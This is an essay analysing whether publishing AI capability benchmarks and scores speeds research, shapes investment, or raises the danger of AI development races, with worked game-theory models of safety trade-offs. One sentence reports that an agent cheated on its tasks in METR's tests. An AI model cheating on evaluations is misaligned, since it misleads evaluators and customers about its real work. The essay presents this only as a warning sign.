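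Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the lab attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organizational investment. The lab's own safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be right if AI assistance is offsetting a slowdown in other sources of progress. Even so, a private index evidently doesn't show why a lab is improving.

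The objection is strong, but developers' private measures are partly based on public ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has a section on an "OpenAI ECI", evidently the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that shows how to put results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Google DeepMind would have had less reason to fund the work if it already had everything it needed. In these cases the method was probably more useful to the developers than any published score, since they can apply it to models that nobody else has seen.

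As a rough estimate, suppose that a developer would have built an equally good test within six months, and that having the public one in the meantime makes its research on the relevant ability 10% faster. The developer gains about 18 days (10% of six months) on that one ability. The gain becomes much larger only if the test is hard to replace or slow progress on that ability is delaying everything else. For comparison, METR estimated in its redacted study of Anthropic that the rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it ran no controlled experiment.

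Smaller developers have more to gain from a public test, because they can't draw on thousands of delegated research tasks. But tests may be becoming more useful to everyone. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Its researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, but an agent with poor judgment can run experiments all night if a program scores the results. Automatic tests are therefore more useful to such a lab than they were when people ran every experiment. These tests don't have to be public, though, and a company with OpenAI's budget can write its own.

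FrontierMath shows that a benchmark can be hard to classify as public or private. Epoch AI announced this collection of hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set, and had verbally agreed not to train on the material it could access.

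The agreement did not remove the benefit to OpenAI, because a developer can compare two versions of a model on a set of problems without training on them. That quick feedback makes a benchmark useful in research. OpenAI's rivals saw only a percentage score, and suppressing it would have kept that information from them and the public while OpenAI still had the problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10%, on a different selection of problems and probably with less computing power. Outsiders could compare this score with OpenAI's only because both were public.

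### The test or the agent design

Some people who discuss AI safety online argue that a good benchmark, together with a striking score on it, advances AI capabilities more than the agent design that earned the score, meaning the software and prompts that helped the model do well. Evaluators often have the opposite concern and worry more about publishing the design than the test. Those making the argument cite ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. They say o3's results on these tests in December 2024 mattered more than any agent software either benchmark's team could have written, because the results suggested that letting a model reason for longer was promising and may have led other developers to change strategy.

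This argument has some merit. A developer's own engineers spend far more time on agent software than an evaluator can, and the next model often makes last year's design obsolete, so an evaluator's agent design would have to be exceptional to make much difference. A hard benchmark may stay useful for years.

The o3 example is weaker than it looks, because other developers had changed strategy before o3's results came out. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, with a chart showing that its accuracy on a high-school mathematics contest rose with computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, and Google released one on December 19, the day before OpenAI announced o3. The harder benchmarks may have convinced people who still doubted, but OpenAI had already published the more important news using a contest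 written for high-school students.

Publishing a test is also different from publishing a score, and the argument treats them as the same. If an evaluator releases a hard test on which every model scores near zero, rival developers learn only what models can't yet do. Results that reveal a promising method usually come from the developer that has it, and that developer can announce them on any respected test. A new benchmark therefore does most to spread a discovery when older tests have become too easy to show it.

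### Investors and governments

Test scores influence investment less directly, and a private demonstration can matter more than a public test. Bill Gates recalls in *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) that in mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model to pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He thought it would take two or three years, but by September GPT-4 had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the following January. Gates had left Microsoft's board but still advised the company. It is unclear whether the exam affected the investment, but the people closest to the decision didn't have to wait for a published score or for GPT-4's public release in March.

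The link between published trend lines and investment is better documented in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that extended trends in computing power and algorithms, illustrated them with test scores, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund of the same name to buy shares based on this forecast, and by the following summer it managed more than $1.5 billion. But that was well under 1% of what the largest technology companies invested that year, and buying shares on the stock market doesn't directly pay for research.

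Published measures also reach politicians, usually as part of a larger story. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, used METR's time horizon as one of its inputs. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked about pausing AI, Vance worried that China might not pause. The scenario had alarmed him about AI and left him thinking about the race with China, but neither reaction led to a particular decision.

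Ordinary buyers and officials seem less impressed by high scores than researchers are. *More than Marketing?* reports interviews with people in product and policy roles, who wanted a good deal of further testing before they relied on a high score. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high one was to get it adopted. If investors think the same way, publishing honest scores could discourage investment as well as encourage it.

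In one clear historical case, measuring progress was followed by less funding. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, compared machine translation with human work. One of its members, the psychologist John B. Carroll, had readers rate translations for intelligibility and for fidelity to the original. (The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind the 2025 definition of AGI is partly named after him.) The committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive, and federal funding for it shrank for years. But the committee also found no shortage of human translators, so funding might have fallen even if machine translation had been rated higher.

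In the present boom, disappointing news has had less effect on investment, and a poor result may lead a company that can afford to catch up to spend more. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025, and DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost for its base model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. The largest technology companies nevertheless invested over $400 billion that year. In April, Meta's Llama 4 took second place on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version it released placed 32nd. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and set up a superintelligence lab.

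Investors can also easily read too much into trend lines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that on September 1 the best models could finish 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80% reliability. His central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When he compares the same models on benchmark tasks and real work, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

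A rough check assumes that OpenAI's two success rates for October apply at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses then passes 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes.

| OpenAI's agents on delegated research | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
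| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents finish half the time grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the length they finish reliably hardly changed. Two points are too few to show whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible, which would make agents look less reliable than they are. But Naam seems right that the public charts leave out something important about everyday work.

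Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only harm from true information. METR's chart is accurate about the tasks METR uses, but an investor who concludes from it that agents can do a week of ordinary office work unaided is mistaken, and spends money because of that mistake. Withholding the chart would prevent the mistake, but so would publishing OpenAI's figures beside it, which would probably reduce investors' enthusiasm.

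### When a test becomes a target

Once developers work toward a test, it may stop measuring what its makers intended, a problem often called Goodhart's law. This limits the harm a benchmark can do by guiding research, since effort that only helps pass the test doesn't bring AGI closer. It also makes the benchmark less useful as a warning, because officials who see a rising score may not know whether the ability has risen too.

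Llama 4's second place on Arena is an example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site rather than general capability. Tests can also be flawed without anyone targeting them. The same report cites a review that found invalid questions in popular benchmarks, from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, both mathematics tests. A lead of a few points means little on a test with so many faulty questions.

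But targeting a test doesn't always ruin it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked ImageNet after a decade in which thousands of researchers had tried to raise their scores on it. They collected new images by the original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the original scores were too high. But the progress was real, because the models kept nearly the same order and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones.

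Hugh Zhang and colleagues did something similar for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), writing more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorized the old ones, but the leading models did about equally well on both. For the leading models, at least, a high score on a famous public test reflected an ability that carried over to new questions of the same kind. It's less clear that such ability carries over to different kinds of work, and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that much of it doesn't.

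A benchmark can also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a surge of papers presenting new benchmarks between 2020 and 2025, mostly about language models and complex reasoning, while the use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. Researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. Each replacement gives developers useful feedback again, but it interrupts the series of scores that a government might have been following. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If so, benchmarks are becoming less useful as warnings where warnings matter most, and developers can instead use internal data that governments don't have.

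### What rising scores can show

Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from specialists in many fields, and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2%. This increase alone does not show that publishing the exam spurred developers to solve it.

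The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools and the early models could not. The exam also included only questions that leading models of the time had got wrong, so the early scores were low by design, and almost any change of model would have raised them somewhat. These differences explain only part of the 66-point rise, and models did become far better at expert questions. But developers would have worked on this without the exam, because customers pay for models that can answer such questions.

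Wider trends don't suggest that the tests sped up research either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the timing roughly fits the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. ARC's prize opened in June 2024, FrontierMath appeared in November and Humanity's Last Exam the following January, all after the turning point in the index. Estimates of turning points are imprecise, so the order of events isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that these three tests started the acceleration.

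Benchmarks may still have contributed in a less visible way. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, and the practice of writing such tasks comes largely from benchmarks. That practice was already established by 2024, so withholding one more test that year wouldn't have ended it.

There is little direct evidence on how benchmarks affect later research. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with other papers on language-model safety. The benchmark papers tended to get more stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with small to medium differences. The two groups did not differ significantly on three other measures of adoption, although the samples were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference. The study compares only popularity, and a topic that is already popular may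 attract both benchmarks and stars. It also covers safety research, where the incentives differ from those in a race to build stronger models.

None of these studies estimates what researchers would have done if a particular benchmark had never appeared, and without such an estimate nobody can reliably measure how much it sped up research. An organization with several new tests could gather some evidence by randomly choosing which to publish first, keeping the others private for a year, and then running new models on all of them. If scores rose faster on the published tests, the organization could write new questions on the same abilities to find out whether developers had made their models more capable or had only trained them for the tests.

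## When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Even if published scores do little to speed up research, developers can learn from them how strong their rivals are. A company that sees a competitor close behind may shorten its safety tests to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They concluded that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. That conclusion depends on a few assumptions, some of which fit AI badly.

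### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

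A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a large gain if μ is 0.5 and a small one if μ is 10.

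Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. Suppose first that nobody knows any capability, so every team chooses the same *s*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

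s = μ / (en),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care, because they have capability to spare. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's choice of safety depends only on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, where the two payoffs are equal, so the leader sets its safety at that level.

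| What teams know | Safety of the winner (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

### Four races

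The formulas give very different answers for different races.

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |
| Two teams, e = 0.1, μ = 2 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The first race becomes more dangerous as the teams know more. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that number, and since the winner's capability averages 4/3, its safety averages 2/3. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions only if it is at least one point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest it takes less than full precautions, and none if the two teams are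 level.

In the second race, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The strongest possible team has a capability of 0.5. If it can't see its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of only 1/3, because the rival might be nearly as strong. If it sees that the rival's capability is 0.1, it raises its safety level to 0.8. It would cut safety to 0.1 if it saw a rival at 0.45, but clear leads are common enough that the average risk falls.

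Openness becomes more dangerous relative to secrecy as capability becomes more important. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% under private knowledge and 9.7% under public knowledge. Under private knowledge, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if every other team is weak too. Under public knowledge, even a strong leader takes risks if it has one close rival.

The third race matters most for extinction risk. Enmity, *e*, is the harm of losing to a rival divided by the harm of a disaster. If a company regards a rival's victory as a loss of 1 and human extinction as a loss of 10, *e* is 0.1, and by the 2013 formulas the risk is half as high with public knowledge as with private knowledge. For *e* to equal 1, the company would have to consider a rival's victory as bad as extinction. Some governments at war might feel that way about an enemy, but it seems a strange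 attitude toward a commercial competitor. A company that doesn't believe in the disaster, or expects to escape it, could still behave as though *e* were high.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. Going from two teams to five in the first race adds at least 25 percentage points to the risk in every column, while publishing everyone's capability adds about 8 points with two teams and half a point with five. If a metric attracts new companies to the race, their entry could do more harm than the information it gives existing ones.

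### Publishing the test and publishing the scores

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 in effect knew almost nothing about their own capability, because they knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI was to build. A measure with a credible endpoint would change that. If an evaluator published only the test, each developer could find out where it stood, which would move the race from the first column of the table to the second. Publishing the scores too would move it to the third.

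Releasing the test adds more risk than releasing the scores, although the natural assumption is that the test is safer to release. In the first race, the test accounts for 33 of the 42 points of added risk. In the second, the test adds 28 points and the scores then remove 11, so an evaluator that had already released the test would do better to release the scores as well. However, large developers now measure their own models in detail, so they already have much of what a released test would give them, without any help from evaluators.

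The practical advice in the 2013 paper supports secrecy less strongly than its main result does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they may need to reach an agreement. They also favor merging teams and reducing enmity, both of which lower the risk in most or all of the cases they consider.

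### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. They consider two states whose scores, after subtracting safety, are *k*₁ and *k*₂. The first state wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂)),

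where the e before the exponent is the usual mathematical constant and not enmity. The number *m* is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5 and 73% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, any lead wins and the 2013 model returns.

Revealing capabilities now has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope and the leader little to fear. States that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Luck weakens the second effect more than the first. If two states know that they are exactly level, each gains only about *m*/4 of a percentage point in its chance of winning for each percentage point of safety it gives up. The equilibrium for level states works out at

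s = 2 / (em),

with *e* again standing for enmity, and again capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level states take full precautions if *m* is about 2, and keep safety at 0.37 if *m* is 6. In the 2013 model they would take no precautions whatever.

Luck also helps weak, careless states win, which by itself raises the risk. Under public knowledge, closely matched states take enough extra care to outweigh this as decisiveness falls. Under private knowledge, states respond more slowly because none knows whether the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch happens at *m* = 6. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge however decisive the race is.

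Two states drawn at random from this example differ in capability by 0.48 on average. When *m* = 6 and both states take equal precautions, a state with a lead of that size wins about 95% of the time. So publicity becomes the greater danger only when a typical leader is almost sure to win. Even then, the difference in risk can be small. In a perfectly decisive race with the same μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge.

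### Is the race to AGI decisive?

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft written mainly about AI, argues that a race is less decisive when researchers don't know which algorithms will work, because a weaker team may find the right one first. If AGI comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, the current gap between the leader and the laggard matters more.

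By that reasoning, the race is most decisive during what Levin and Maas call the runway, the period when spending can complete the work. The atomic bomb followed this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly well. Secrecy and spending rose together, and the United States later tested a bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

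The evidence on AI is mixed. Spending on computing power has grown enormously, which points toward a decisive race. But if METR's central estimates are right, the lead in time horizon passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back between November 2025 and February 2026. A lead that lasts a month or two does little to decide who wins unless the race is about to end.

A published trend line might affect the race even if it revealed nothing about any one company. States in the model act on their beliefs about decisiveness, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk needlessly. A smooth curve such as METR's may lead executives to believe that resources reliably produce results. But the curve for the whole industry can be smooth even when the lead changes often, and an executive who noticed those changes would have less reason to cut corners for a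 small advantage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for governments choosing between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, the only stable outcome is for both to race. A pause is stable in more cases when the states are unsure how much capability superintelligence requires, or whether anyone can build it, because neither can be confident of winning. A credible endpoint would reduce this uncertainty. The model also gives a reason to publish evidence of danger, since both states prefer to pause once they think losing control would be harmful enough.

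### When the losers are dangerous too

A company that loses the race can also cause a disaster, because it keeps its models and may have tested or sold dangerous ones during the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' precautions, with a weight of γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

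Risk rises as the loser's precautions count for more. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, as a country bears only part of the harm from its own carbon emissions. The loser is also likely to be the weaker side, which tends to take less care. In the first race, where nobody knows anything, counting both sides' precautions equally leads each side to cut its safety from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to one half. That increase is larger than the whole effect of information in the original example.

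This weakens the argument that an evaluator can make a race safer by publishing its results. A clear lead still lets the leader relax, but a developer far behind can do damage whether or not it thinks it can win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest on the Effective Altruism Forum that sharing safety knowledge is one remedy. They also caution against changing one's mind too much because of any single model, including their own.

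### What a published score tells a rival

The public-knowledge case assumes that each team sees every other team's capability exactly. AI metrics come nowhere near this. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October 2026 gave the following 50% time horizons:

| Model | Developer | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
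| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

A horizon of eight hours would fall inside all three intervals. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But METR (2026) said in a note on the measure's limits that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. After joining METR, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she found it "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" at the top of the range.

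Small leads on ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same coding benchmark with different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted.

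Even a precise score wouldn't reveal the size of the lead, which drives behaviour in the model, because, as Fithian found, a tenfold gain in time horizon is much easier in one part of METR's scale than in another. Published scores also describe the past, while a company worried about a competitor wants to know about the model that the competitor hasn't released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities, and METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

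Luck in the race makes it less worthwhile to cut corners, but noise in the scores only leaves a company unsure whether a rival is close. That uncertainty puts the company part of the way back to private knowledge, which is the more dangerous case in several of the examples above. Noisy scores can even make developers look tied when one is well ahead. If the scores' intervals overlap, the leader's managers may think they have no margin for safety.

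Developers already know something about each other, because they can test rivals' released models, hire each other's staff and watch how much each spends on chips. A new public score therefore changes their beliefs less than moving from the second column of the table to the third would.

### Whether safety costs speed

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Some precautions do involve this tradeoff, such as waiting a month for outside testers, but others improve the product. An agent that cheats on its tasks, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tests, is a nuisance to customers as well as a warning sign, so a company may fix the problem to win the race. Learning that a rival is close would then lead it to put more effort into that kind of safety.

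Rivalry doesn't always favor speed either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but they may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A score showing that a competitor is about to release something powerful could encourage either response. The direct trade-off still reasonably describes part of the problem, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps it. In that paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on market size.

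### The cliff at the finish line

The most extreme result in the 2013 paper, that evenly matched teams abandon all precautions, comes from the rule that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post written partly with Nuño Sempere, points out that under this rule an infinitesimal cut in safety gives either of two matched teams a large jump in its chance of winning. No finite fear of disaster can outweigh that gain, so each team keeps cutting safety below the other's level.

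Without the cliff, a team has to compare two ordinary quantities. The post derives a test for small changes: move resources from safety to speed only if

You gain by trading safety for a better chance of winning when the relative fall in the chance that your AI is safe, divided by the relative rise in your chance of winning, is less than the relative loss if the rival wins.

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. Skipping some tests would raise its chance of winning to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, and lower its chance of safety to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. Because the fall is half the gain, skipping the tests is worthwhile only if a rival's win would be worth less than about half as much to the company as its own. Suppose it values a rival's safe AI at 80% of its own. If it thinks the rival is equally careful, it loses only 20% of the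 value when the rival wins, so it should keep the tests. If it thinks the rival's AI is only half as likely to be safe as its own, the loss rises to 60% and skipping the tests becomes worthwhile.

In a race, a developer's opinion of its rival's precautions can matter as much as the rival's capability, because a developer that trusts its rival to be careful has less to gain from beating it.

Real AI companies probably don't face a sharp drop in payoff between first and second place today. Nobody knows exactly where the finish is, and the company in second place still has customers. One reader of the post objected that the incentive to cut corners comes from the steady rewards along the way, because a slightly stronger model brings in money now and pays for the next one. If so, the pressure would persist without a finish line, but it would be more constant and depend less on whether a rival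 is one point behind or three.

In the models so far, each team also chooses its safety level only once. These models leave out firms that watch each other over time, which *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers, and firms that decide whether to warn others of a danger, which *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) covers.

### How people behave when they can see the score

The closest thing to direct evidence is an online experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90%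 depending on the version of the game. Players could see their rival's position, accumulated risk and last choice.

Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. This differs from the 2013 model, where the danger comes from a close race, whoever is in front. In the full analysis, the effect of position was barely significant when they took account of each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113).

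The rival's last move was a much better predictor of what a player would do. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were a little under twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The researchers caution that this is an association and doesn't establish cause. Since all players saw the scores and each other's moves, the experiment also can't show whether hiding the scores would have made people more careful. But players seem to have responded more to how their rival was racing than to who was ahead, and AGI metrics report only who is ahead. An evaluator about to publish two nearly equal scores might therefore reduce the danger by also publishing what each developer had done to make its model safe, provided that both had done a good deal.

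## When hidden progress is the greater danger

Players in the online experiment could respond to each other round by round, unlike the teams in the earlier race models. Real companies also watch each other for years and can change course. If two companies would each slow down as long as the other did, secrecy is itself a problem because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, which examines what two such firms would need to know about each other before either would stop.

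### Stopping because the rival will follow

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant pace until each decides to stop permanently. Let *t* be the time a firm has spent in the race, which also measures how advanced its technology is. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster may destroy both firms' profits forever. The chance of this per unit of time is the hazard, λ(*t*). Once both firms have stopped, no disaster can happen, as if it lay at some unknown level of technology that neither had reached.

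Suppose that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier then advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than a ceiling. The ceiling is the first time *t* at which

(proportional gain in profit from slightly better technology) ≤ λ(*t*),

where the gain is what a firm would get by moving ahead of a rival that stays at level *t*. At the ceiling, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this. The rival could pull ahead, but the extra profit would no longer cover the risk, so it stops as well. If the first firm didn't expect its rival to follow, stopping would only give away the lead and leave the danger in place.

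For example, suppose that the hazard is 0.2e^(0.4*t*) and that two level firms each gain 0.8 from a small step ahead. The ceiling is the time when the hazard reaches 0.8, which is *t* = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5. In one of the paper's examples with these values, a monopolist would stop at about 1.9, because a firm far ahead already has most of the market and gains less by extending its lead. The chance of disaster is 44% by then and 78% by the ceiling, so perfect observation limits the race but doesn't make it safe. The firms count only their own lost profits, and they would stop earlier if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

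### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is the chance of noticing per unit of time, so the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and an endless race is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop can still exist, so slow detection does not guarantee disaster.

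The critical detection rate is simple when own technology raises profit at a constant rate α, the rival's technology lowers it at a constant rate β, and the hazard λ is also constant. If *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, an endless race is an equilibrium when ω is below

*r*α / (λ − α + β).

With *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, this is 1/15, so firms can tolerate an average delay in news of almost 15 units of time. They can tolerate such a long delay because, at that hazard, they have only a 37% chance of surviving one more unit of racing.

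With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium of this example. But each firm still prefers to stop second, so the frontier can overshoot the ceiling while they wait for each other. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

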